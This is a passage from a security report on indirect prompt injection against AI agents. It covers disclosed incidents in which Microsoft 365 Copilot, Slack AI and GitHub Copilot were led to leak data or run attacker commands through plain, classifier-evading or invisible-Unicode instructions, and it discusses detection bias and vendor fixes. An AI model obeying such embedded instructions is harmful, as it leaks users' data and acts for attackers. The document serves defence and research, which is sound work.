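Damianakis and Psounis classified 13 named incidents that companies and researchers disclosed between 2024 and 2026. All 13 involved giving or changing instructions, and five imitated the format of a trusted source. Only one used obfuscation, or two if documented variants count. These counts follow the PIAtlas rule, which treats text hidden only on screen as a delivery method, not as obfuscation.

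Three of the incidents illustrate the range:

- **EchoLeak** could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data without any action by the user. The instruction was in ordinary language, worded to avoid a classifier, and came with a pretext.
- **Slack AI** could also leak data. The attack combined an instruction with a fake error message.
- **GitHub Copilot** could run an attacker's commands on a programmer's computer. The original attack used a plain instruction in a code comment, and a variant used invisible Unicode characters.

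These 13 case reports show that an attack can work on a real product, and how, but not how often such attacks happen. They are not a random sample, and Damianakis and Psounis caution that the set is small and leans towards systems connected to tools. Even if the sample were random, one obfuscated case out of 13 would be compatible with a true share anywhere from under 1% to about 36%. The set also offers little evidence about why obfuscation was so much more common in the LLMail-Inject contest.

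Plain wording may have been enough in most of these incidents because the victims could not see the text and the products had weak filters or none. If so, obfuscation could become more common as filters improve. Researchers also have less reason to disguise an instruction when a plain one already demonstrates the vulnerability.

### How detectors shape the record

Missing cases do not distort every source in the same direction. Suppose that attackers send 1,000 emails with plain, polite instructions and 1,000 with instructions in invisible characters. A security company's detector catches 30% of the first group and 95% of the second. The company would then find 300 plain instructions and 950 encoded ones, and could truthfully report that 76% of the attacks it caught used encoding, although the real share was half. (All these numbers are invented.)

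A phrase search of the web errs the other way, because it finds plain wording and misses encoded text. Disclosed incidents depend on what researchers choose to investigate and what companies let them publish. Averaging the three kinds of source would not cancel out these errors, since nobody knows how large each one is.

A company can plant attacks to learn which ones it misses. Trent recommends sending messages with known injections to a test mailbox connected to the agent, then checking that the agent does not act on them. This gives a detection rate for the planted messages, but not for disguises the testers did not think of. A company can also keep old emails and rescan them whenever its detector improves, which can reveal attacks it missed at the time.

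### How vendors responded

Companies have responded differently to reports that their agents treat invisible tag characters as instructions. *Amp Code*, a post on security researcher Johann Rehberger's blog, Embrace The Red, describes this weakness in the coding agent Amp. Amp's maker, Sourcegraph, fixed it.

In September 2025 the security company FireTail reported that Gemini also processed instructions in these characters. Google declined to make a change and, according to BeyondMachines, classified the problem as social engineering, meaning the manipulation of people. Earlier that year, researchers had shown that hidden text in an email could alter Gemini's summary of it. Google responded that it was adding several layers of defence, according to TechSpot.

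The argument for calling such attacks social engineering is that a person still has to act on the false summary. The email report made a similar point when it rated the risk as moderate. But people normally protect themselves from social engineering by reading messages critically, which they can't do with text they can't see. The argument also fails when an agent can act alone. The October invoices contained instructions for the agent itself to forward the email, so no person had to believe a summary.

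A vendor can remove the invisible characters, warn the user or ask for confirmation before the agent acts. Embrace The Red's *Amazon Q Developer for VS Code Vulnerable to Invisible Prompt Injection* recommended in July 2025 that Amazon strip or neutralise the tag characters or add other safeguards such as human approval, and that it also watch for suspicious Unicode. Removing the characters stops only instructions hidden this way, while confirmation can also stop plainly worded ones.

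None of these responses covers every form of injection, and some vendors now acknowledge this. Gavish (2026), writing for Google's security team in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, says this is not a problem a company can solve once and then stop working on. Damianakis and Psounis note that OpenAI has also said publicly that prompt injection can be contained but not solved.
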